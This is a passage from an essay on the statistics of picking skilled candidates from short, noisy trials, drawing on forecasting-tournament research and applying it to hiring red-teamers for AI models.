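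A single correlation also doesn't show whether a test is wrong more often about high scorers or low scorers. *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* (Allred, 1991) presents two constructed sets of 1,000 people in which test and job performance had the same correlation, 0.65. In one set, everybody with a high test score did well in the job, while low scorers ranged from hopeless to excellent. In the other, low scorers did predictably poorly, while high scorers' performance was hard to predict. A trial against a well-defended model probably resembles the first set, because it's hard to break such a model by luck but easy to fail through bad luck. If so, success in the trial is a stronger reason to select someone than failure is to reject them.

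### Why winners disappoint

The 20 people with the best scores on five tasks average 1.755 standard deviations above the average of all candidates. If they took another five-task trial, they would average about 0.82, even with no change in their skill. Their first scores reflected both skill and good luck, and only the skill carries over to the second trial. This is regression to the mean, and it affects the lowest scorers too. If an employer sends the 20 lowest scorers on a course and tests them again, their average score will rise even if the course is useless.

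Luck also adds more to the winner's score as the number of candidates grows. With ten candidates and five tasks each, the winner will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, of which 0.8 is luck. With 200 candidates, the winner's lead is about 2.7, of which 1.5 is luck. Even if all 200 were equally skilled and succeeded on 20 percent of attempts, there would be a 72 percent chance that at least one of them succeeded on six or more of ten attempts. That person would look exceptionally skilled, and a public red-teaming competition with thousands of entrants will produce several people like this. Some winners do keep their lead. Superforecasters, the most accurate forecasters in a tournament, largely kept theirs in later seasons, but one result isn't enough to identify such people.

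The remedy is to shrink each score toward the average in proportion to how unreliable it is:

estimated skill = average + reliability × (score − average)

In the earlier example, where candidates' success rates averaged 20 percent, ten attempts had a reliability of 0.40. With three successes in ten, Ana's estimated rate is therefore 24 percent rather than 30, while Ben's, with one success, is 16 percent rather than 10. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to eight. Carla succeeded on 17 of 60 attempts, a raw rate of 28 percent, slightly below Ana's. But 60 attempts have a reliability of 0.80, so Carla's estimate is about 27 percent, which puts her ahead of Ana.

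*On the accuracy of classifying hospitals on their performance measures*, by He, Selck and Normand, uses the same formula for hospitals with different numbers of patients. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of sepsis care in Germany, reports that earlier research found shrunken scores predict a hospital's later results better than raw scores. If all candidates do the same number of equally reliable tasks, shrinking doesn't change their order, but it still helps the employer estimate how well the top candidate will perform. When candidates come from very different backgrounds, their scores should be shrunk toward their own group's average, since there is little reason to assume that a professional who has a bad day resembles a typical beginner.

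Selection also makes a good trial look less predictive than it is. When an employer compares the trial scores of the people it hired with their later performance, the correlation is weaker because everyone hired scored high and their scores vary little. In the five-task trial, the correlation between score and skill is 0.68 among all 200 applicants but about 0.36 among the 20 hired. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* corrects for this effect in British medical schools, where entrants' marks varied about 73 percent as much as applicants' marks. A testing institute could avoid most of the problem by also hiring a few people with middling scores.

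### Testing in stages

Giving all 200 applicants 25 tasks each would take 5,000 task attempts, most of them by people who clearly won't be hired. The employer could instead give everyone five tasks, then give the best 50 another 20 each. Each stage would take 1,000 attempts, for a total of 2,000.

| Plan | Task attempts | How many of the 20 hired are truly in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks each | 1,000 | 9 |
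| Ten tasks each | 2,000 | 11 |
| Five each, then 20 more for the best 50 | 2,000 | 13 |
| 25 tasks each | 5,000 | 14 |

The staged plan does nearly as well as the full trial with 40 percent of the work. Its main weakness is that the first cut permanently removes about five of the 20 best people, so the employer should cut leniently and, if necessary, do less testing in the second stage. The final ranking should use all 25 tasks, because the survivors' first-stage scores are still informative even though they reflect some good luck.

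Setting a separate pass mark for each stage is riskier because the marks' combined effect is easy to misjudge. In one example in *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, half of the candidates pass each of two tests whose scores have a correlation of 0.30, but only 30 percent pass both. *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors* (Waller, 2023) provides free software that does this calculation for any number of tests.

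An employer can take staging further by deciding after every attempt whether to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald described this kind of test in 1945. Suppose a good red-teamer succeeds on 30 percent of attempts and a poor one on 10 percent. A success is three times as likely from the good one, so each success multiplies the odds that the candidate is good by 3. Each failure multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. The employer starts at even odds and stops when they reach 19 to 1 either way, which keeps the chances of passing a poor candidate and of failing a good one to about 5 percent each. Three successes in a row are enough to pass, while failing takes at least 12 attempts. On average the test takes roughly 20 to 25 attempts, compared with about 40 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

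The saving from sequential testing grows as the employer demands more certainty, and approaches three-quarters. However, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) show in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* that this saving depends on knowing the two success rates in advance and being unsure only which candidate has which. When the rates are unknown, the theoretical advantage disappears for normally distributed scores, and on pass-or-fail tasks a fixed-length test can even need fewer attempts. This comparison is a little unfair to sequential testing in practice, because to choose the right fixed length, an employer would have to know how far apart the candidates are, which the trial is supposed to find out.

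### Why the best are slow to rank

Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how to find the best of several options, under the name "ranking and selection". Computer scientists call it best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Here, each arm is a candidate and each pull is one task. Results in both fields show that the number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the skill gap. Random error in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many tasks.

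In the invented trial, an employer who wants a 95 percent chance of putting two people in the right order needs about eight tasks each if they are two standard deviations apart in skill. A gap of one standard deviation takes 31 tasks each, half of one takes 123, and a quarter takes about 490. The best two people out of 200 are typically about a third of a standard deviation apart, so ordering them takes about 280 tasks each. The people in 20th and 21st place are only about 0.03 standard deviations apart, and ordering them would take more than 30,000 tasks each, though it hardly matters which of the two the employer hires. A trial can therefore exclude weak candidates quickly but would take impractically long to rank the strong ones.

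For a whole field of candidates, the total amount of testing needed is roughly the sum of these inverse squares. When the employer wants the best 20, Kaufmann and colleagues measure each person's gap from the nearest candidate on the other side of the cut, so borderline candidates take up most of the testing. An efficient procedure drops people as soon as they are clearly behind and keeps testing the rest. Paulson introduced this approach in 1964.

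Mathematicians settled the exact form of this cost in September 2026. Besides the sum of inverse squares, there is an additional cost because the employer doesn't know in advance whether the gaps are large or small. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, proved that the best possible number of tasks is proportional to

(sum of 1/gap²) × [log(1/error rate) + gap entropy]

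The gap entropy measures how widely the testing effort is spread over gaps of different sizes. It is zero if all the gaps are similar. If four groups of candidates with very different gaps each account for a quarter of the sum, it is log 4, or 1.4. At an error rate of 5 percent the other term is 3.0, so not knowing the gaps increases the total by nearly half. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) also proves the conjecture. The formula leaves out a constant multiplier, so an employer can't use it to calculate how many hours a trial needs, but it does show that no method can avoid the inverse-square relationship.

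An employer can shorten a trial by settling for less than the best candidates. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) considers how to find a group of online workers that is close to the best. The number of tasks needed depends on how large a shortfall the employer will tolerate, and doubling the tolerance cuts that number by three-quarters. An employer who needs just one person above a fixed standard can save even more time. *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (2023) proves a lower limit on the testing needed that depends only on the candidate furthest above the standard, if anyone is above it. If nobody is, the employer has to rule out every candidate, and those just below the standard take the longest.

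These methods assume that all candidates are available throughout. With rolling applications, the employer has to decide whether to give the current applicant another task or reject them permanently. *Online Multi-Armed Bandit* (2017) formulates this problem for crowd workers who arrive one at a time. A fixed standard is easier to use in this case than a ranking, because the employer hasn't yet seen the later applicants.

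### Choosing a team

Everything so far ranks people separately, but a developer usually hires a team, and the best individuals may not make the best team. Suppose Ana finds six faults in a model, Carla finds five of the same six, and Ben finds three that neither of them noticed. Ana and Carla have the highest individual scores, but together they find only six faults, while Ana and Ben would find nine.

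This is a serious objection to individual ranking whenever people share the same training and favourite tricks. The employer can address it by scoring each person's marginal contribution, which is the number of extra faults a team finds with that person on it. The simplest procedure is to hire the top scorer first, then keep adding whoever contributes the most new faults. Another is to split the credit for each fault equally among everybody who found it, which gives Ana 3.5 points, Ben 3 and Carla 2.5. Either method also works with severity scores instead of counts. Both require all candidates to attack the same model and somebody to decide which reports describe the same fault.

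Sometimes the employer sees only what a whole team produced. *Polynomial-time Algorithms for Multiple-arm Identification with Full-bandit Feedback* (2019) shows how to pick out expert workers in that case by trying different groups and observing each group's total output. But the method treats that total as the sum of the members' separate contributions plus noise, so it can't detect when one member duplicates another's work.

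Marginal contribution is probably a noisier score than a count of faults found. Two people with identical skills will find different faults by chance and look complementary. Ben's score also depends on who else was in the trial, since a fourth candidate with his interests would halve it. The employer should therefore test the candidates on a second model to see whether Ben again finds faults the others miss.

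Who ranks highest also depends on how the measures are weighted. *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights* randomly reweighted the measures behind American hospital ratings 100,000 times. Nearly half of the 2,700 hospitals reached the top tenth at least once, and only 62 percent of those with five stars were in the top tenth at least half the time. An employer who decides how to weigh novelty against severity after the trial could justify hiring almost anyone who did reasonably well.

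A sensible compromise is to exclude weak candidates by their individual scores, which takes few tasks, and then choose among the rest by what each would add to the team. The remaining candidates' scores are too close to rank, so the employer loses little by preferring those who find faults the others miss.

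## What forecasting tournaments show about reliability

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence on how quickly skill shows up in people's results. Thousands of people answer the same questions, later events show who was right, and many of the same people return the next year. Two forecasters who give a probability for the same election on the same day face the same task, so their results are directly comparable. Comparing two doctors or two red-teamers requires guessing whose patients were sicker or whose target was easier to break.

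Much of the evidence comes from a forecasting contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), it attracted more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Five academic teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

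### How the project chose its best forecasters

The project used the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. On a yes-or-no question, its version was:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − probability given to the right answer)²

Suppose Ana gives an event an 80 percent chance. She scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If she always says 80 percent and is right four times out of five, her long-run average is 0.32. She never scores close to that on a single question, so one result depends far more on luck than on skill.

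Forecasters could update their forecasts as often as they liked until the outcome was known, and their score on a question was the average of their daily scores while it was open. Anyone who skipped a question got their group's average score, so the final ranking partly depended on how many questions people answered. Other forecasters traded play-money contracts in prediction markets, and the project ranked them by their earnings.

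Each season lasted about nine months, and the four seasons had 85, 114, 147 and 136 questions with known outcomes (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). At the end of a season, the project invited the top 2 percent of each group to become superforecasters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, a review by Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) of ways to find good forecasters, recommends much the same procedure to anyone who has the resources. They suggest starting with thousands of people and asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months.

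### How well the winners held up

About 70 percent of superforecasters in the Good Judgment Project kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters. These figures are often quoted as proof that the project found skill rather than luck. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, traces both to page 104 of Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*.

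The correlation of 0.65 and the 70 percent return rate are hard to reconcile. If scores follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.65 means that only about a quarter of one year's top 2 percent would place in the top 2 percent again the next year. For 70 percent to do so, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. The 70 percent may refer to a looser standard, since the project let superforecasters keep the title unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the regular forecasters. The best forecasters may also have been far ahead of everyone else, or they may have improved after their promotion.

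Atanasov and Himmelstein's review gives much lower correlations from Atanasov and colleagues, who compared people's percentile ranks in consecutive seasons. They did this separately for markets and for polls, where people state probabilities directly.

| Comparison | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Polls, seasons 2 and 3 | 412 | 0.37 |
| Polls, seasons 3 and 4 | 244 | 0.44 |
| Markets, seasons 2 and 3 | 237 | 0.25 |
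| Markets, seasons 3 and 4 | 508 | 0.18 |

The main known difference is that these figures leave out everyone who became a superforecaster. Only 2 percent of each group qualified in a season, but superforecasters made up a larger share of the people who came back. In season 3 there were 126 of them, alongside the 649 ordinary forecasters in the comparison between seasons 2 and 3. If the missing people were exactly the top sixth, leaving them out would lower a correlation of 0.65 to about 0.56.

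That still leaves a sizeable gap. Some of it may come from the superforecasters' new working conditions, which could have raised their second-year scores and therefore the correlation across all forecasters. The figures may also cover different seasons and use different scores. An employer choosing among ordinary candidates should probably expect a correlation closer to 0.4 than to 0.65.

Market earnings are less reliable than Brier scores because a single large bet can largely determine a trader's earnings for the season. Red-teaming competitions that rank people by prize money may have the same weakness if one big bounty outweighs dozens of smaller results. Yet the best traders did about as well as the best poll forecasters when both groups worked in the same elite teams in season 3. As with the dialysis clinics mentioned earlier, a score that is unreliable for ranking most people can still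 identify the exceptional ones.

### Did the project find talent or create it?

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project moved superforecasters into teams with one another, and these teams were more likely than other groups to share news and ask questions. Working in a team helps in itself. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock and Gardner's finding that teams were on average 23 percent more accurate than individuals. Someone who had only been lucky while working alone might therefore have done well again after joining an elite team.

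The superforecasters' scores didn't regress to the mean for two years in a row, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), by Mellers and colleagues. Skill alone probably doesn't explain this, though it is often taken as a sign of pure skill. Even skilled winners should slip a little when they lose the luck that helped them win, so something else probably made up for it, such as better teammates, practice or stronger motivation. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

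Season 4 is a better test of how much was discovered. That year, 122 superforecasters traded individually in their own prediction market instead of joining an elite team. Of these, 82 had come from ordinary markets and 16 from polls in which people worked alone, so most had probably never been on an elite team. The table gives the Brier scores of each group's combined forecasts on 136 questions.

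| | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | 0.173 | 0.215 | 20% |
| Team polls | 0.156 | 0.203 | 23% |

The superforecasters' advantage was almost as large without elite teams, so teamwork can't have been the main reason for their success. This is good evidence that the project had found real skill, but it isn't conclusive, because 62 percent of the ordinary forecasters were new that season, while the superforecasters had experience and could see the prices set by other excellent traders.

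Both explanations matter to a testing institute. If it promotes its best red-teamers to a better-equipped team and they keep doing well, it learns little about whether its trial works. It would learn more by leaving a few high scorers where they are, or by giving a few middling scorers the same promotion.

### How early a record becomes useful

The Good Judgment Project picked its winners at the end of a season, but an employer would like to identify skilled people much sooner. IARPA's follow-up contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, is better suited to this question because it randomly assigned forecasters to research groups, which had only a season of six to eight months to find the skilled ones. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) analysed one group's forecasters over two seasons.

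| | Season 1 (2018) | Season 2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 unpaid volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions posed | 188 | 398 |
| Questions answered by the average person | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between first and second half, simple scoring | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Same correlation, item-response scoring | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Variance explained by personal traits alone | 0.14 | 0.11 |
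| Variance explained after 80 questions resolved | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Variance explained after 200 questions resolved | – | 0.53 |

The volunteers in season 1 chose which questions to answer, and the analysis kept those who made at least five forecasts. Before the season, they spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge. The workers in season 2 came from the online platform Mechanical Turk and had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session to be paid. Their set of tests was about a third as long.

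Letting people choose their questions makes their averages hard to compare. One person may forecast an election three months ahead and another the night before, when nearly everybody knows who will win. The simple scoring method compares people with others who answered the same question, but it ignores timing. Item-response scoring, which comes from educational testing, estimates the properties of the questions and the skill of the people together. Himmelstein and colleagues first rescaled the Brier scores so that a few huge misses wouldn't dominate, then fitted this model:

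accuracy = A + (B − A) × e^(−c × time left) + w × skill + error

Here A is the accuracy of an average forecaster when the outcome is far off, and B is their accuracy just before it is known. The constant c describes how fast questions get easier as the outcome approaches. The weight w describes how much skill matters on a given question. Someone one standard deviation above average in skill should score 2 points higher if w is 2, and half a point higher if w is 0.5. Questions that everyone gets right have a weight near zero and hardly affect skill estimates.

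The "variance explained" in the table is the share of the variation in people's accuracy on later questions that a statistical model could account for. The model used people's past accuracy, number of forecasts, test results, age, gender and education. In season 1, the share reached 0.57 with item-response scoring after 80 questions had resolved, compared with 0.34 for simple scoring. In season 2, it was only 0.35 after 80 questions and took 200 to reach 0.53.

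The two seasons look more consistent if we count forecasts instead of questions. By the time 80 questions had resolved, the people in the season 1 analysis had made an average of 203 forecasts each, including updates, while those in season 2 had made 34. So 80 questions provided much less evidence about each person in season 2 than in season 1.

These figures also make prediction look easier than it is, because the model was fitted to the same later forecasts that it explained. Himmelstein and colleagues ran a stricter test, building the model on one set of questions and checking it on another. With item-response scoring and no trait tests, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.41 in season 1 and 0.55 in season 2. Luck in the final scores lowers these correlations, so they probably understate how well the method identifies skill.

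In both seasons, past performance became a better predictor than personal traits after only 20 questions had resolved. By then, the average person in season 2 had made just nine forecasts. This is encouraging for short trials, but the traits explained very little, so a record can be more useful than an intelligence test and still be far too short to rank people.

"Past performance" here also includes how active people were. In season 1, the number of forecasts was the best predictor at first, and accuracy overtook it only after about 40 questions. Many of those forecasts were updates to earlier ones, so the number may partly measure diligence. When the analysis penalised extra complexity, adding performance data didn't clearly improve the season 1 model until 60 questions had resolved. In season 2, when pay had evened out people's effort, accuracy was the better predictor from the start.

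Item-response scoring may not be worth the extra effort for most employers. In the stricter test, it did no better than a simpler method that adjusts only for timing and each question's average difficulty. It can also be unreliable when people answer few of the same questions. In data from the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that item-response estimates correlated at only 0.30 with ordinary Brier-based scores. They suggest simpler scores for open tournaments and item-response models for settings where most people answer most questions.

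### How many questions a reliable score needs

Himmelstein and colleagues don't calculate how many questions a reliable score would need, but the Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough answer. In season 2 the average person answered 55 questions, or about 27 in each half, and simple scores in the two halves had a correlation of 0.54. If we treat that correlation as the reliability of 27.5 questions, the reliability of one question is:

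0.54 / (27.5 − 26.5 × 0.54) = about 0.041

By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes about 94 answered questions, and skill starts to outweigh luck after about 24. With item-response scoring, where the correlation was 0.66, reaching 0.80 takes about 57. These estimates are crude because people answered different questions and different numbers of them.

The average volunteer answered only 14 questions in season 1, or about seven in each half, though a few answered many more. Each half posed 94 questions, so readers who assume that the correlation of 0.36 is based on 94 answers per person will think forecasting skill is much harder to measure than it is.

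A single forecasting question reveals less about a person than a single practical task did in schools and the armed forces, where the reliability of one task was 0.12 to 0.32. But forecasts are quick to make. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), which covers 743 people and 199 events, reports that participants in the Good Judgment Project spent an average of 3.6 minutes on a question. At that speed, 94 questions would take less than six hours, not counting updates, which is close to the four hours a medical examination needs to pass a reliability of 0.80. Tournaments take months mostly because everyone has to wait for the outcomes.

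Other results suggest that far fewer questions are enough. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe an analysis of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters who worked alone. Each person's questions were randomly split into two sets of about 21, and scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.75. By the same arithmetic, 29 questions would give a reliability of 0.80.

The smaller number is probably too optimistic for hiring. A random split mixes questions from the same months, so someone who was unusually keen that year does well in both halves. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition compared earlier questions with later ones, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. The 515 people were also relatively committed, as each had made at least two forecasts on at least ten questions.

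If 21 questions have a reliability of 0.75, 43 should have about 0.86, yet the correlation between ordinary poll forecasters' ranks in consecutive seasons was only about 0.4. Excluding superforecasters explains part of this drop, and much of the rest probably comes from real changes in people's interest, free time or ability. More questions in the first season can't remove the uncertainty these changes create, so an employer who wants to know how red-teamers will do next year should test them again after a few months.

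### Smaller, smarter crowds

Even an imperfect ranking can be very useful for choosing a group. In 2014, Mannes and colleagues and Goldstein and colleagues separately showed that small crowds of people with good records tend to beat larger, less selective ones. Atanasov and colleagues found the same in season 4 of the Good Judgment Project. The average forecast of two elite teams, or 24 to 28 people, had a Brier score of about 0.176, where lower is better, compared with 0.228 for the average of more than 300 ordinary forecasters.

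Adding more superforecasters helped little. The average of all ten elite teams scored 0.166, about 6 percent better than two teams. Choosing good forecasters improved accuracy more than using a sophisticated method to combine their forecasts.

An organiser can keep every forecaster and give the better ones more weight instead. In the first season of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, weighting people by their item-response scores improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.271 to 0.238. Weights based only on personal traits did almost as well, at 0.239. In the second season the score improved less, from 0.339 to 0.324 with item-response weights and to 0.331 with trait weights. Traits can therefore be useful for weighting a crowd even when they are poor at ranking individuals.

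The case for small crowds is weaker in red-teaming than in forecasting. Averaging a poor forecast with a good one can make the result worse, but a mediocre red-teamer who finds one new fault adds to what the developer knows. A large crowd may also try more languages and more kinds of misuse. Small, select groups make more sense when somebody has to read every report, or when several raters' judgments are averaged.

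### What changes in red-teaming

Red-teamers usually see at once whether a model has given them the forbidden answer, so an employer could collect 94 results in days instead of months. This mostly removes the long wait that makes forecasting talent slow to find. It also leaves less need to substitute other measures for outcomes, such as the Forecasting Proficiency Test or proxy scores that compare people's forecasts with the crowd's. The figure of 94 doesn't carry over to red-teaming, though, because an hour-long attack on a model may reveal much more about a person's skill than a four-minute forecast.

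Quick feedback also has a drawback, because a red-teamer can repeat a working trick at once and the repeats add little new evidence. A forecaster who waits three months for an outcome can't use it to improve the next day's forecast. Forecasting questions can still overlap, for example when several depend on the same war, but the organiser chooses the questions and can limit the overlap.

Red-teaming tasks are also much less standardised than forecasting questions, which have the same answer for every forecaster. A model may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next, its developer may change it halfway through the trial, and someone must decide whether an answer was harmful enough to count. These differences add error that forecasting scores don't have, so red-teaming scores are probably less reliable than forecasting scores based on the same number of equally informative tasks.

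Statistical adjustment can make up for some of this, but it needs a lot of data. Himmelstein and colleagues used data from hundreds of forecasters to estimate how hard each question was and how much skill mattered on it. A company with a dozen candidates can't estimate difficulty and the effect of skill well for each target model. It would do better to give every candidate the same fixed versions of the same models, and enough separate runs that one lucky response doesn't decide the result.

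## Short tests taken before there is a track record

The Good Judgment Project needed about nine months to find its superforecasters, and few employers can keep applicants waiting that long. Researchers have tried to shorten the wait by testing the kinds of reasoning that forecasting requires, and by comparing people's forecasts with a crowd's forecast rather than with the outcome. Both approaches work well, but they are better at identifying weak candidates than at telling good ones from the best.

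### The one-hour forecasting test

Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a one-hour test of forecasting ability, described in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2024). It combines reasoning tasks with questions about real future events. Some tasks test whether people take account of base rates (how common something is in general), and others test whether they revise a probability by the right amount when they get new evidence. Both skills predicted forecasting accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

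One of the forecasting questions asked how much US food prices would rise in the year to May 2024. Candidates answer with five numbers, chosen so that they see a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent chance of the outcome being at or below each one. Somebody who feels sure gives five numbers close together. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, divide each error by how much the quantity has varied in the past, which puts a miss on petrol prices and a miss on inflation on the same scale. They then model the typical size of a person's errors as:

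spread of errors = question difficulty / e^(a × skill)

The constant a measures how strongly skill affects errors on a given question. If a is 1, someone one standard deviation above average in skill makes errors about 37 percent as large as the average person's.

Asking for five numbers makes each question much more informative. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared this format with the usual one, in which people divide 100 percent among several ranges. In a sample of 1,147 people, scores on six questions at the start of the study correlated with scores on six at the end at 0.58 in the five-number format and 0.26 in the usual one. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 18 questions in the five-number format and 69 in the usual one. The rough figure for the Hybrid Forecasting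 Competition was 94.

Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest why. When the outcome is roughly what everybody expected, good and mediocre forecasters get similar scores in the usual format. When it is a surprise, the only people with a perfect score are poor forecasters who happened to put all their probability on an unlikely range. But some people gave their five numbers out of order in the new format, so a low score may partly mean that a candidate misunderstood the question. A practice question would be an easy precaution.

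### What 75 percent means

Scores on the Forecasting Proficiency Test explain 75 percent of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. Early accounts of the test put the figure lower, at more than 60 percent for the whole test and about 40 percent for the reasoning tasks alone.

The reason for the increase is unclear. The lower figure may come from the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, in which forecasts from the middle three surveys explained 66 percent of the variance in accuracy in the first and last. Those two surveys had only 12 five-number questions per person in total, which gives a reliability of about 0.73 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Even a perfect measure of skill could explain only about 73 percent of the variance, because the rest is luck. The 75 percent figure therefore probably relies on more questions or on a statistical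 correction for luck. Either would be legitimate, but the change from 60 to 75 percent doesn't prove that the test itself got better.

The gap between the whole test and the reasoning tasks matters more in practice. The test takes the candidate an hour, but the employer can't score the forecasting questions until the outcomes are known. In the data that Setti and colleagues analysed, people answered the first questions about ten weeks before the outcomes and the last ones a month before. An employer who wants a result the same day can use only the reasoning tasks, which explain 40 percent of the variance in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.63.

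The top 20 percent of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But only two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an employer who accepted only people above that point would reject a third of them.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are as good as superforecasters. A cut at the 75th percentile would leave about 250 people, including 13 of the 20. The share of excellent people would rise from 2 percent to about 5, making the longer trial that follows much cheaper, but the other seven would be permanently excluded. Staged testing again loses good people early, and the remedy is still a lenient first cut.

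Some of those low-scoring superforecasters may have owed their title to luck, while others may have a skill that an hour-long test can't measure. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that the accuracy of people's last forecast on each question was more consistent across questions than the accuracy of their first, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.68. They suggest that last forecasts also reflect how much effort people put into updating, which is a stable habit. A one-hour test would also underrate red-teamers who find faults by trying for a week after everyone else has given up.

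### Choosing the most informative tasks

An employer can shorten a set of reasoning tests by dropping those that add little information about a candidate. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, worked out how to do this, using data from the same project. They treated each test as one question in a larger exam and estimated its information function, which describes how precisely the test measures people at each level of ability. Giving a hard test to someone who has failed everything so far, or an easy one to someone who has passed everything, adds little information.

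An adaptive test uses these functions to choose which test to give next. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person. The computer estimates the candidate's ability from the result, picks whichever remaining test is most informative at that level, and repeats. It can also divide each test's information by the minutes the test takes, so that it chooses a quick test over a slightly more informative one that takes ten minutes.

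A test of denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 because 8 is the bigger number, usually did best by this measure. It takes two or three minutes, and its scores alone correlated at more than 0.5 with forecasting accuracy. The table shows what longer testing added in a pilot study of 170 people who signed up through Facebook.

| Tests taken | Median time | Correlation with forecasting accuracy |
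|---|---|---|
| Six quick, informative tests | 17 minutes | 0.61 |
| The same six and two longer ones | 38 minutes | 0.67 |
| All 20 | 103 minutes | 0.70 |

A larger study of 1,194 people found a correlation of about 0.67 between scores on the full set of tests and forecasting accuracy. A correlation of 0.7 means the tests explain about half the variance in accuracy. If scores follow a normal curve, the person with the better test score is also the better forecaster in about 75 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both correlations are close to the 0.68 between score and skill in the invented five-task trial, where slightly under half of the people hired belonged in the top tenth.

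This is a high correlation for about an hour of puzzles, and much higher than earlier research would suggest. In the tournaments that Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed, single tests of this kind mostly had correlations of 0.15 to 0.30 with accuracy. Averaging many tests raises the correlation, as does using more reliable forecasting questions. The participants also differed. Tournaments attract people who already enjoy forecasting, while surveys that recruit more widely include people who struggle with the questions, and any sensible test will tell the two groups apart.

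An employer who has already screened CVs should therefore expect a correlation below 0.7. If the screen halved the variance in test scores, the correlation would fall to about 0.57. Nearly all the tests were also more informative about below-average people than above-average people. Merkle and colleagues say their model caps scores at the highest and lowest in the original data, so it can't show that someone is better than everyone in that group.

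The adaptive ordering is less impressive than the tests themselves. Merkle and colleagues only simulated it, using results from 146 people who had already taken every test, and the computer chose nearly the same order for everyone. They suggest a fixed order may be enough. In the simulation, extending testing from 30 minutes to an hour raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.67, and further testing added almost nothing.

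A red-teaming trial could benefit more from adapting its difficulty to each candidate, because target models vary widely in how hard they are to break. Someone who breaks a weak model in two minutes should move on to a stronger one. But the organiser would first have to give the same targets to a large group to find out how hard each one is, and Merkle and colleagues considered even 170 people a small sample for this. The organiser would also have to keep the old models available, since a new version would need new difficulty estimates.

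It seems plausible that these puzzles predict performance among evaluators who weigh evidence, such as METR's reviewers, who had to decide how much a small survey could show. It is much less obvious that they predict who can trick an image generator into ignoring its filters. An employer could check fairly easily by giving the 17-minute set to red-teamers whose results it already knows.

### Scoring people against the crowd

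A crowd's average forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, so people who tend to agree with the crowd are probably accurate too. A proxy score can therefore grade a forecast immediately by comparing it with the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an intelligence agency that can't wait for world events before it decides whom to hire.

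The method requires the crowd to be unbiased, meaning that its forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average for events of a given true probability. It doesn't have to be right about each event. Plain averages tend to be too cautious, so Witkowski and colleagues push them away from 50 percent. If p is the average forecast, they use

p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

which turns 70 percent into about 84.

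They tested the method on 426 Good Judgment Project forecasters and 98 questions, using only forecasts from each question's first week. With 30 questions, the person with the better proxy score was also more accurate on other questions in about 65 percent of pairs, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein. If scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis of 515 forecasters found a higher correlation, 0.52, for proxy scores based on people's first forecasts. In the same data, fluid intelligence tests had a correlation of only 0.27 with accuracy. A track record predicts accuracy better still, but it can't be scored until the questions' outcomes are known.

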